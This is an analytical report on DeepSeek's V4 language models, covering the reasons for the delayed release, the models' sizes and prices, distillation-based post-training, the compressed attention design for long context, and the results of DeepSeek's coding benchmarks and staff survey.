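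Some of these accounts could be true together. In one kind of post-training, a model generates many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating those answers is inference, even though it is part of training. DeepSeek reports that its method of grouping experts made such workloads up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek could have used Huawei chips to generate some of the trial answers and Nvidia chips for pre-training, which would give Huawei "a role". No source has reported that it did this.

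By the summer, DeepSeek models had been post-trained on Huawei chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported one example in June, and noted that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference but struggling with training, which is far more complex. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from July, covers post-training of the V4 models on a large Ascend system. Both examples came after the release, and neither shows how DeepSeek trained the original.

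DeepSeek probably did most of V4's training on Nvidia chips, but it is uncertain which ones. ChinaTalk thinks the company was limited to the older Hopper generation, which contradicts reports that it used Blackwell chips.

### Trouble with training

36Kr gives a somewhat different account of Huawei's role, blaming the late release on moving DeepSeek's *training* software from Nvidia to Ascend and on changes in how the company made decisions. One insider told the outlet that people at DeepSeek disagreed about the direction of training and that Liang had made demands that were hard to reconcile with the work. DeepSeek also had what 36Kr called a relatively serious training failure in mid-2025.

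This may be the same failure that the Financial Times reported in August 2025, when DeepSeek could not train R2 on Huawei chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) adds that government officials had encouraged the company to use them. If DeepSeek then trained V4 on Nvidia chips, it had spent months on a switch to Huawei chips that it could not complete.

A failure in mid-2025 helps explain why V4 arrived 16 months after V3, but not why the January 2026 plan slipped, because the planners already knew about the failure. ChinaTalk's claim that a failed run probably delayed V4 "by months" could therefore be true of the 16-month wait without explaining the 66-day slip.

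DeepSeek has confirmed a different problem in its technical report, where it describes "notable instability challenges" while training V4. The model's error kept jumping, and returning to an earlier saved copy helped only temporarily. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the layers that contain the experts, and found that the router, which chooses experts for each token, seemed to make those values worse.

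DeepSeek limited the extreme values. It also chose the experts with a slightly older copy of the model, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer changed in step. This second remedy made training about 20% slower while it was on, but DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump and describes the total slowdown as negligible. Researchers do not yet fully understand why either remedy works.

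The technical report does not link these problems to a missed date. They probably came too early to affect the February target, since employees had a version of V4 to test by 9 January. Post-training could still have gone badly after that, but none of the accounts of the delay describes this.

### Too little computing power

DeepSeek was short of computing power when it released V4. In a footnote to its Chinese announcement, translated by ChinaTalk, it said that "constraints on high-end compute" limited how much traffic V4-Pro could handle. It expected to cut the model's price considerably once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume.

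The footnote is about the service after launch. DeepSeek released V4 in April without enough chips to serve everyone, so the shortage alone cannot have set the date. It could have slowed the earlier work if V4's training and testing had to share machines with the chatbot. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital and an outside observer, told AFP in April that the wait pointed to the difficulty of building advanced models without free access to Nvidia's best chips. CnTechPost saw a similar sign in a DeepSeek outage of nearly 12 hours in late March, but outages have many causes.

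Leaked remarks attributed to Liang also support this. In July a transcript of a 20 May meeting with investors spread online, and Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) published it with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced the text and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. According to Huxiu's summary, DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading US companies have, so its researchers can run fewer experiments. Liang also recalls first setting a high price for a new model, whose name the software garbled, because he feared too much demand, and later cutting the price to a quarter.

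Stanciuc (2026) reports in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that the company suspended a funding round after the remarks spread. The suspension makes the transcript more likely to be broadly genuine, but it doesn't confirm the numbers. The evidence also concerns DeepSeek's resources in general, and does little to explain why V4 wasn't released in February.

### A target that was never firm

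The delay may also have had no special cause. Mid-February was an internal target, and software projects often miss those. The Information had warned that the schedule could change, and DeepSeek never announced the date, so it never had to explain missing it.

Events in the summer make this more convincing. On 29 June DeepSeek publicly announced that the official version would be released in mid-July, about 16 days later. V4-Flash took 32 days and V4-Pro took 45, nearly three times as long as planned. The leaked plan of 9 January had allowed 39 days until the Lunar New Year, and the preview took 105, also nearly three times as long. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that DeepSeek's schedules were optimistic even when the company set them in public and at short notice.

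An optimistic schedule and the work for Huawei probably both contributed to the 66-day delay. The Huawei explanation has the most reporting behind it and fits the timing best, because Chinese chipmakers were adapting V4 in the same weeks that DeepSeek missed its date. Only DeepSeek could say how much of the delay that work accounts for.

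## The two models and the place of coding in them

DeepSeek released two V4 models on 24 April, although the accounts of the January report describe only one. V4-Pro is the flagship, and V4-Flash is a much smaller model that answers faster and costs far less to use. The sources may have used "V4" for the whole family, so this is hardly an error, but it is unclear which model the employees had tested. The Information called V4 a flagship, so they probably tested an early version of Pro, which makes Pro the fairer model to compare with Claude and GPT.

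### Sizes, licence and prices

The sizes below come from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*. Willison recorded the download sizes and prices on launch day.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Text used in pre-training | 32 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
| Download size | 160 GB | 865 GB |
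| Launch price per million input tokens | $0.14 | $1.74 |
| Launch price per million output tokens | $0.28 | $3.48 |

Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3, and Flash has fewer than half as many. Flash uses about a third as many parameters per token as V3, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests. Willison thought Pro was the largest open-weight model so far, ahead of Kimi K2.6, which has 1.1 trillion parameters.

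Both models have a context window of a million tokens and are released under the MIT License. DeepSeek also published the base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training, so other developers can refine them. Running either model takes a lot of memory. Even Flash is more than three times as large as the 48 gigabytes of combined memory on the two gaming cards that Introl had mentioned in January. Willison hoped to run a slightly compressed Flash on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory.

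Users can choose between three levels of reasoning effort, which DeepSeek calls Non-think, High and Max. DeepSeek trained each level with a different length limit and a different penalty for long answers. Max also adds an instruction to the prompt that includes the words "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". Pro scored 7.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, in Non-think mode and 37.7% at Max. With the official V4-Pro in August, DeepSeek added a low setting for simple tasks and recommended high for everyday agent work.

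At launch, Pro's output tokens cost less than a quarter of GPT-5.4's price ($15 per million) and about a seventh of Claude Opus 4.7's ($25). Flash's output was cheaper than even GPT-5.4 Nano's ($1.25). The saving on a whole task can be smaller, because a model that reasons longer produces more tokens.

The day after the launch, DeepSeek cut Pro's price by 75% until 5 May, as Gülen (2026) reported for Dataconomy. It later made the cut permanent from the end of May, according to the notice in Hacker News' *DeepSeek makes the V4 Pro price discount permanent*. In the leaked investor transcript, Liang described setting a high price for a new model and later cutting it to a quarter of that, so the model whose name the software garbled was probably V4-Pro.

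Prices went up again in August. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists $3.96 per million output tokens for the official Pro at peak times (working hours in China) and half that at other times. The official Flash costs $1.32 at peak times, nearly five times its launch price.

### What each model is for

TechNode described Pro as the model for demanding work and Flash as the one for users with limited computing power or money. In its release note, DeepSeek said Flash came close to Pro in reasoning and matched it on simple agent tasks. The technical report gives more detail on where Flash falls short.

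Flash trailed Pro most on factual knowledge. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, Flash scored 34.1% and Pro 57.9%, both at Max effort. DeepSeek's engineers had expected this, since a model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts. Flash also trailed on difficult agent tasks. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, it scored 73.2% and Pro 83.4%. Among the coding tests, the gap was widest on Terminal-Bench. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that depends more on reasoning, the models were only two points apart.

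This ranking applies to the April previews. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* also reports that the official Flash later overtook Pro on independent tests. Pro's extra parameters therefore did not guarantee better results once Flash had received more post-training.

### From specialists to a single model

Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not good at following instructions or working through problems. DeepSeek turned V4's base models into the released ones in two stages. It first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, then combined their skills in one model. Each specialist was a complete model, unlike the "experts" inside a mixture of experts.

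To make a specialist, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on good examples from one field. It then used Group Relative Policy Optimization, its version of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. For a coding task, the score can come from running tests on the program. For work that software cannot easily check, such as an essay, the model grades the answers against a list of criteria, and DeepSeek trained it to grade as well as to write.

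Combining the specialists is difficult. Averaging their weights can weaken the skills that each one learned, and so can training one model on every kind of task at once. DeepSeek had used mixed training of that kind for V3.2. For V4 it switched to on-policy distillation, in which one model (the "student") learns from the specialists (its "teachers"):

1. The student receives a prompt, such as a programming problem, and writes its own answer.
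2. At each point in that answer, the coding specialist calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token. V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 of them.
3. Training compares these probabilities with the student's and adjusts the student to bring the two closer.
4. The process repeats with prompts from other fields, using more than ten specialists in all.

Training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

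$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

$\pi_\theta$ stands for the student's probabilities, $\pi_{E_i}$ for those of specialist $i$, and $w_i$ for the weight that DeepSeek gives that specialist. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the specialist gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the student gives each 50%. The divergence is then 0.51. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, it falls to 0.04.

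"On-policy" means that the student trains on its own answers. If it trained only on the specialists' answers, it would get no practice at recovering from mistakes that the specialists never make. DeepSeek also compares the student's and specialists' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, whereas earlier researchers usually looked only at the token the student had picked. The full comparison takes more computation but gives steadier corrections.

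DeepSeek used the same recipe for V4's successor and changed only the data and the tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

### A coding model or a general one

V4 can reasonably be called a coding model. DeepSeek claimed the best agentic coding results of any open model and said its staff were already using V4 for such work. Late in pre-training, the engineers added data from agent tasks to improve V4's coding. They also built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated computing environments) at once, where models can practise using tools and running commands. On its inference dashboard, the research firm SemiAnalysis describes V4's positioning as "explicitly agentic and coding-first".

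DeepSeek also advertised that V4 works with Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw, and in August it added a one-click setup for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These integrations are limited evidence that V4 focuses on coding. DeepSeek's service accepts requests in Anthropic's format, which makes it easy to connect to tools built for Claude, and DeepSeek had already run V3.2 in Claude Code for its December tests. OpenClaw is a general assistant, not just a coding tool.

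DeepSeek's own description of V4 was broader. Its release note opened by welcoming readers to the "era of cost-effective 1M context length", and the technical report's full title is also about long context. In the model card, DeepSeek (2026) calls V4 a "general-purpose AI model" and gives question answering and general agent tasks as example uses.

Coding was one of four kinds of practical work in DeepSeek's private tests of Pro, along with Chinese writing, web search and office work. In everyday Chinese writing, Pro's answers won 62.7% of comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro's and lost 34.1%. For the office tests, DeepSeek's engineers wrote 30 tasks from 13 industries, including one to draft a joint marketing proposal for a bubble tea brand and the Beijing Subway. Human judges, who did not know which model had done which work, rated Pro's work at least as good as Claude Opus 4.6's 63% of the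 time. DeepSeek ran these comparisons itself, so the scores need some caution, but the choice of tests shows what it wanted V4 to be good at.

Pre-training also improved V4's knowledge more consistently than its coding, as these percentages for the base models show:

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
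| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench (programs that use software libraries) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

Pro roughly doubled V3.2's scores on both tests of factual knowledge. In coding, it scored clearly higher than V3.2 on HumanEval but lower on BigCodeBench. In December 2025, DeepSeek had named a lack of world knowledge as one of V3.2's main weaknesses, and that seems to be where V4's pre-training helped most. The table is weak evidence of how well the finished models code, because much of that skill comes from post-training.

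Efficient long context is useful for coding as well. An agent that works on a program for hours builds up a long record of commands, files and errors, which the model has to keep taking into account. On launch day, Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, called V4's scores "competitive, but not SOTA" (state of the art) and said that the real innovation was efficient long context, which made V4 a good choice for agents. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* also treated the new attention design as the main technical advance. But efficient long context also helps lawyers and scientists who work with long documents.

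V4 is best described as a general model that is strong at coding, with agent work as a priority. It is also newly pre-trained, not another revision of V3. The Information's original description of a flagship with strong coding ability was right on both points, while Reuters' "focused on coding" was too narrow.

### Training without degradation

The January sources also said that V4 kept learning throughout training without its performance degrading. DeepSeek reported jumps in the model's error, which seem to count against this claim. It calls its two remedies for the jumps SwiGLU Clamping and Anticipatory Routing.

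SwiGLU is a calculation inside each expert that multiplies pairs of numbers. One number in each pair, the gate, controls how much of the other gets through. If both are large, their product can be extremely large. DeepSeek kept the gated number between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, which kept the product between about −100 and 100. It applied these limits throughout the training of both models.

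The engineers used a method called Anticipatory Routing, which ran the data for an upcoming training step through the model early and saved the router's choices of experts. The model used those saved choices when the step arrived, even though the rest of the network had changed slightly by then. After a jump in the error, the training system automatically went back to a recent saved copy of the model, trained with Anticipatory Routing for a while and then returned to normal training.

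V4's architecture also has a safeguard against the signal growing too large as it passes through the network's layers. Small increases can build up. If the signal grew by 10% at each of Pro's 61 layers, it would end up more than 300 times as large. V4 splits the signal into four streams and mixes them between layers, using a grid of numbers in which no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1, so the mixing cannot make the overall signal stronger. DeepSeek calls the design Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections and adopted it because an earlier version without these limits often made training unstable.

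The January sources were wrong if they meant that V4's training ran smoothly throughout. But they may have meant that the model did not lose ability, which would fit the engineers' report that neither remedy harmed its performance. The sources could also have been describing a period after the engineers had fixed the problem.

The claim might instead refer to post-training. The technical report says that on-policy distillation avoids the "performance degradation" that often comes with other ways of combining skills, which is close to the wording in accounts of the January report. But DeepSeek gives no scores for the separate specialists, so outsiders cannot tell how much of each one's skill the final model kept.

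The engineers do not fully understand why their remedies work, so the next large training run could become unstable in some new way. That does not show that V4 got worse during its own training. The January claim remains unproven, mainly because it was so vague.

### Engram and image generation

The January rumour that V4 would use Engram, DeepSeek's lookup table for fixed knowledge, was wrong. The V4 report cites the Engram paper only at the end, as an example of something DeepSeek plans to explore.

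That paper, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), describes a module that uses short runs of tokens to find entries in the table. The surrounding text then determines how much influence each entry has. The researchers tested the module in a model with 27 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of Pro's size. The small scale of that test may be why DeepSeek left the module out of V4, since the engineers say that, to reduce risk, they kept many components they had already tested.

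DeepSeek did use Engram in its next model, V4.1-Flash, which came out on 10 September. It has 196 billion Engram parameters in addition to 552 billion in its main network. People who predicted Engram in January correctly guessed where DeepSeek's research was heading but were one model too early.

The Financial Times' sources said in February that V4 would generate images and video as well as text. The April models handle only text, and the engineers wrote that they were still working on other kinds of data. On 21 August, DeepSeek released V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, which accepts images. In its introduction, which appears in Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp*, DeepSeek describes it as the first experimental multimodal model in the V4 family.

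Three weeks later, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash with "native visual understanding". The model can interpret a chart or check a screenshot of a web page it has built, but its output is still text. Neither the V4 preview nor V4.1-Flash has the image and video generation that the newspaper's sources had described.

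## Long coding prompts

According to the summaries of the January report, V4 had made significant progress with very long coding prompts. This is certainly true in the narrow sense that V4 accepts about eight times as much text as V3.2 did and needs far less computation and memory to process it. There is much less evidence about how accurately V4 handles long code. DeepSeek's two published tests at a million tokens use material other than code, and the most thorough independent test of long coding sessions covers only V4-Flash, which did badly.

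### Why long prompts are expensive

When a model writes a token, its attention layers compare that token with earlier ones. Each layer needs two sets of numbers for every earlier token, a key to compare with the new token and a value that holds the information to pass on. The software stores these keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token.

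A long prompt therefore takes more memory and more computation. The cache grows with every token, and each new token has to be compared with more entries.

One common design stores eight keys and eight values per token in each layer. Each has 128 numbers at two bytes per number, so a token takes 4,096 bytes of memory per layer. A model with 43 layers, like V4-Flash, would need about 176 kilobytes per token, or 176 gigabytes for a million tokens. An Nvidia H100, a chip many AI companies use, has 80 gigabytes of memory, which must also hold part of the model.

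Coding agents run into this problem more than chatbots do, because their record of commands and files keeps growing. Hugging Face's launch-day article, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, calls a million-token window "just capacity, not performance", since developers can use the window only if each step is practical to run.

### How V4 shortens the cache

V3.2's sparse attention still had to store and score an entry for every earlier token. V4 also merges entries, so there are fewer to store and score. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes two kinds of attention layer that merge them to different degrees.

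**Compressed Sparse Attention** merges a little and then selects:

1. The layer merges the entries of every four tokens into one. Each number in the merged entry is a weighted average, and the model learns how to set the weights from the text. If four tokens have the values 2, 4, 0 and 10 and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, the merged value is 7.
2. A small component called the lightning indexer scores every merged entry for its relevance to the current token.
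3. The layer keeps the entries with the highest scores, 1,024 of them in Pro and 512 in Flash, and ignores the rest.
4. The layer attends to the selected entries.

In the first step, each merged entry also draws on the four tokens before its own four, so neighbouring entries overlap. There is still only one entry for every four tokens.

The indexer calculates its scores with this formula:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{h=1}^{64} w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q_{t,h}\cdot k_s\right)$$

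Here $k_s$ is a short description of merged entry $s$, and each $q_{t,h}$ is one of 64 queries that the indexer derives from the current token $t$. The product $q_{t,h}\cdot k_s$ is large when the query and the description match well. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and $w_{t,h}$ sets how much each query counts. The indexer multiplies with four-bit numbers, which are imprecise but fast. DeepSeek also stores the scores less precisely, which doubles the speed of the selection while keeping 99.7% of the entries it would otherwise have chosen.

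Pro's 1,024 entries cover about 4,096 tokens of text, twice as many as V3.2 attended to. Flash's 512 entries cover about 2,048 tokens, the same as V3.2.

**Heavily Compressed Attention** merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one, without overlap. This leaves few enough entries that the layer can attend to all of them without an indexer. But it loses detail, since 128 tokens might be a dozen lines of code, and a single entry is unlikely to preserve every variable name in them.

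Both kinds of layer also keep a "sliding window" of unmerged entries for the latest 128 tokens, partly because recent text usually matters most. A token can attend only to merged entries that were complete before its own group began, so without the window a heavily compressed layer could miss up to 127 of the tokens just before the current one.

The heavily compressed layers cover the whole text in little detail, while the sparse layers process a few selected places in more detail. The first two of Pro's 61 layers are heavily compressed, and the rest alternate between sparse and heavily compressed. Flash's first two layers use only the sliding window. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), a paper that tests a different method on Flash, counts 21 sparse layers and 20 heavily compressed ones among the remaining 41.

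After a million tokens of text, one layer handles the following numbers of entries for each new token. V4's layers also read the 128 entries in the sliding window.

| Type of attention | Entries stored | Entries scored for selection | Entries attended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1,000,000 | None | 1,000,000 |
| V3.2 (if its window were long enough) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,048 |
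| V4-Pro, Compressed Sparse Attention | 250,000 | 250,000 | 1,024 |
| V4-Pro, Heavily Compressed Attention | About 7,800 | None | About 7,800 |

The amount of computation grows much more slowly with the length of the text, but it still grows because the indexer has to score every merged entry.

### How much V4 saves

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens V4 needs the following shares of V3.2's computation and memory:

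| | Computation per new token | Size of the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 27% | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 10% | 7% |

The cache figures are plausible. V4 Pro stores about one entry for every eight tokens, averaged over its layers, whereas V3.2 stores one for every token. That alone would reduce the cache to around 13% of V3.2's, and the rest of the reduction could come from differences in the size of the entries.

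A later DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, gives the successor's cache as 890 bytes per token, roughly a quarter of V4-Flash's. V4-Flash must then use about 3,600 bytes per token, or 3.6 gigabytes for a million tokens. This is 2% of the 176 gigabytes calculated above for the common design, which matches the V4 report's claim.

The computation figures are less useful for judging attention alone, because Flash has about a third of V3.2's active parameters and would need less computation per token even with the same attention. Pro has more active parameters than V3.2 but needs only 27% of the computation, so its saving must come from attention. The comparison is also partly hypothetical, because V3.2's context window is limited to 128,000 tokens and nobody could use it with a million.

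Because of these savings, DeepSeek made a million-token context the default in all its official services on the day of the preview. It also stores the merged entries on disk, so when an agent resends the same files and history with its next request, the service can load those entries instead of processing the text again.

V4 uses some of the extra context to keep all its reasoning throughout conversations that involve tools. V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so in a long session it had to reconstruct that reasoning. The change does not help in harnesses that pass tool results to the model as user messages, and DeepSeek recommends switching reasoning off for those.

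The official V4-Pro has the same structure as the preview plus a module for faster output, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, so the attention design carries over. In September, however, DeepSeek dropped the heavily compressed layers in V4.1-Flash, where several layers instead share one set of merged entries. DeepSeek had already described the architecture as relatively complex in the V4 report and promised to simplify it.

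### Accuracy at a million tokens

DeepSeek trained V4 on progressively longer sequences, from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. Among long documents, it prioritized scientific papers and technical reports. It then tested the finished models on two benchmarks with a million tokens of context.

OpenAI's MRCR benchmark tests retrieval from long conversations. Each conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them, such as the third poem about the same animal. CorpusQA questions require the model to combine information from a large collection of documents. DeepSeek considers CorpusQA closer to real use.

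| Model and reasoning effort | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| V4-Pro (Max) | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| V4-Flash (Max) | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (High) | 76.3 | 53.8 |

On both tests, V4-Pro scored more than nine points below Opus 4.6 and more than seven above Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek ran all the models itself so that the settings would match. It left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of the queries. It did not report results for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 either, so the tests cannot show whether V4 was ahead of its January rivals on long texts.

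Flash came close to Pro, even though it has far fewer parameters and selects half as many entries. Reasoning made a much bigger difference than size. With reasoning off, Pro fell to 44.7 on MRCR and 35.6 on CorpusQA, and Flash fell to 37.5 and 15.5. V4 probably won't use a very long prompt well if a developer turns reasoning off to save time or money.

The technical report describes retrieval on MRCR as highly stable up to 128,000 tokens, with a visible decline after that. V4 is therefore most reliable within the length that V3.2 could already handle. According to Hugging Face's reading of DeepSeek's chart, Pro's accuracy stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and drops to 0.59 at a million.

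That last figure does not match the 83.5 in DeepSeek's table, and neither source explains why. The table may average scores over prompts of many lengths up to a million tokens, while the chart shows each length separately. If so, 59% is the better estimate of Pro's performance with a full window, and the scores for Opus and Gemini may be averages too.

Neither benchmark includes V3.2. The only direct comparison is on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding and reasoning over long texts, which DeepSeek ran on the base models. V3.2 scored 40.2%, Flash 44.7% and Pro 51.5%. This is good evidence that V4 understands long texts better than its predecessor, in addition to fitting more text in its context window.

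### Long prompts made of code

Retrieving a poem from a long conversation is different from working on a large program. To change a function safely, a programmer has to find every place that uses it, even indirectly, and understand how each one depends on it. A model could do well on MRCR and still miss one of those places.

In its coding tests for the preview, DeepSeek limited the context to 512,000 tokens, less than the full window, and each task to 500 steps. It did not report how long the sessions became.

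DeepSeek's September paper has results for longer tasks. Its V4 scores are probably from the official versions, because they are higher than the preview's on tests that appear in both papers. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which DeepSeek cites as an example of extremely long tasks, V4-Pro completed 11.8% of the tasks and V4-Flash 7.6%, while Claude Opus 5 completed 43.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 34.4%. V4-Pro did better on NL2Repo-Bench, in which a model builds a whole code repository from a written description. It scored 61.5, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 56.8 but behind Opus 5's 75.3.

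These rivals are much newer than the ones DeepSeek's employees could have used in January, so the gaps are not evidence against the leak. The successor, V4.1-Flash, completed 30.0% of Terminal-Bench 3.0 with a context window the same size as V4-Pro's, so window length did not limit V4-Pro's performance.

Testing the January claim directly would mean putting whole repositories of different sizes into the prompt, asking questions that depend on several files, and measuring how accuracy changes with prompt length. No independent tester appears to have published scores from such a test of V4-Pro.

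The closest evidence is an unsigned article, AI Productivity's *DeepSeek V4's 1M Context Window Tested Against Real Codebases*. It says an unnamed developer gave V4 three codebases of 45,000, 180,000 and 520,000 tokens and asked it to trace dependencies, find bugs and make changes across files. In the smallest, V4 correctly traced function calls through eight files. The article puts the practical limit at about 150,000 tokens, but it gives no scores and does not identify which V4 model the developer used. None of the codebases was between 45,000 and 180,000 tokens, so it is unclear where that limit comes from. The limit roughly agrees with DeepSeek's own statement that retrieval declines after 128,000 tokens, but the article gives too little detail to count as confirmation.

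*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on long agent sessions. It contains 100 proposals for new features in 29 large open-source systems, including Python and the database DuckDB. A typical proposal is about 5,000 words long and explains what the feature should do, but the model must work out which parts of the code to change. The human programmers' solutions changed an average of about 5,500 lines in 65 files.

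The researchers tested V4-Flash in five harnesses at its second-highest reasoning effort. They probably used the official version, since they cite DeepSeek's notice of the Flash update. They did not test V4-Pro.

| Model | Tasks solved, depending on harness | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10–14% | $15.30–$43.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3–5% | $4.40–$11.70 |
| Kimi K3 | 1–5% | $11.50–$22.40 |
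| V4-Flash | 0–1% | $0.50–$1.40 |

These sessions did involve long prompts. V4-Flash processed 22 to 28 million input tokens per task, an average of 110,000 to 160,000 per turn, though most of them were presumably the same text sent again each turn. It could keep working at that length for about a dollar per task, as its attention design was meant to allow, but it almost never finished the task.

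Reading long prompts was probably not the main difficulty. The repositories average 2.4 million lines. Even at five tokens per line, that is 12 million tokens, far more than fits in V4's window, so every model had to search for the relevant code. Across all the models, the most common failure was finding only some of the files that needed changing. When Peng and colleagues added a list of files and a description of the interfaces from the human solution, V4-Flash solved 17% of the tasks, up from 1% in the same harness. Opus 5 rose from 14% to 34%.

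## DeepSeek's own coding tests

DeepSeek has not published the coding tests that its employees ran before 9 January. The closest substitute is a private benchmark in the April technical report, on which V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 but finished one task behind Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek also ran the preview on public benchmarks, where V4-Pro did best in contest programming. But on every test of agentic coding, at least one of its main US rivals scored higher.

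### The R&D Coding Benchmark

The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, calls the private test the R&D Coding Benchmark. More than 50 of DeepSeek's engineers contributed about 200 difficult tasks from their own work. The tasks included adding features, fixing bugs, diagnosing problems and refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They involved CUDA, PyTorch (a toolkit for building AI models), Rust and C++. Each task came with its original repository, an environment for running the code, and human-written scoring criteria. DeepSeek then filtered the tasks for quality and kept 30.

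| Model | Pass rate | Tasks passed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 14 |
| V4-Pro (Max) | 67% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 73% | 22 |
| Probably Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 80% | 24 |

The 80% score most likely belongs to Opus 4.6 in thinking mode, because DeepSeek's Chinese announcement of the preview placed V4 behind that model. Every percentage matches a whole number of tasks, which suggests each model had one attempt at each task.

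V4 passed one task fewer than Opus 4.5, and two fewer than Opus 4.5 with thinking. With only 30 tasks, a difference that small could easily be luck. The standard error of V4's pass rate, a measure of how much it would vary from one set of 30 similar tasks to another, is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times 0.33}{30}}\approx 0.09$$

That is about 9 percentage points, so V4's pass rate on a much larger set of similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 84%. The test cannot show whether V4 or Opus 4.5 is better.

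DeepSeek writes that V4 "significantly outperforms" Sonnet 4.5, but even a lead of six tasks is not conclusive. If V4 passed all 14 tasks that Sonnet passed, plus six more, two equally good models would differ that much by chance about 3% of the time. If Sonnet passed one task that V4 failed and the lead was still six, the figure rises to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. DeepSeek did not publish results for individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can check which case applies.

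DeepSeek's staff could also have favoured V4 without meaning to. They chose the tasks, and the technical report does not explain why about 170 of the 200 failed the quality filter. If engineers removed tasks because the scoring criteria seemed to reject good answers from V4, for example, V4's score would have gone up. The report doesn't name the harness, and for the Claude models it states whether thinking was on but not the effort level.

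V4 did not beat Opus 4.5 even with those possible advantages. Companies rarely publish private tests that their own product loses, so this result is more believable than a narrow win would have been.

It is not clear whether the employees used an early form of this benchmark in January. If they did, they probably found V4 ahead of Sonnet 4.5 but not ahead of Opus 4.5, since the preview was still slightly behind Opus after 15 more weeks of work. The benchmark includes no GPT model, so it provides no evidence on the GPT half of the January claim.

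### What DeepSeek's staff thought of V4

The technical report also describes a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers who had all used V4-Pro for agentic coding in their daily work. DeepSeek asked them whether V4-Pro was ready to be their default and main coding model, compared with other frontier models. Of these, 52% said yes, 39% leaned towards yes and fewer than 9% said no. Respondents found the model satisfactory on most tasks but said that it made trivial mistakes, misread vague prompts and sometimes reasoned for too long.

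The respondents were judging their own employer's product and knew which model they were using. The survey also left out anyone who didn't use V4-Pro for daily work, which could include engineers who had tried it and gone back to something else.

Respondents were also not asked whether V4 was better than Claude or GPT. An engineer might reasonably choose a slightly weaker model as the default because it runs on the company's own machines, costs less and keeps private code away from a competitor. Still, the answers show that by April it was easy to find DeepSeek insiders who thought highly of V4's coding, which fits what The Information's sources had said.

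DeepSeek made a more specific comparison in its Chinese announcement, posted on WeChat on 24 April. According to OODA Loop's *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*, the company called V4-Pro its "go-to agentic coding model". Staff said that V4-Pro was better to use than Sonnet 4.5 and that its output was close in quality to that of Opus 4.6 without thinking. It was still behind Opus 4.6 with thinking. DigitalToday, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the same ranking.

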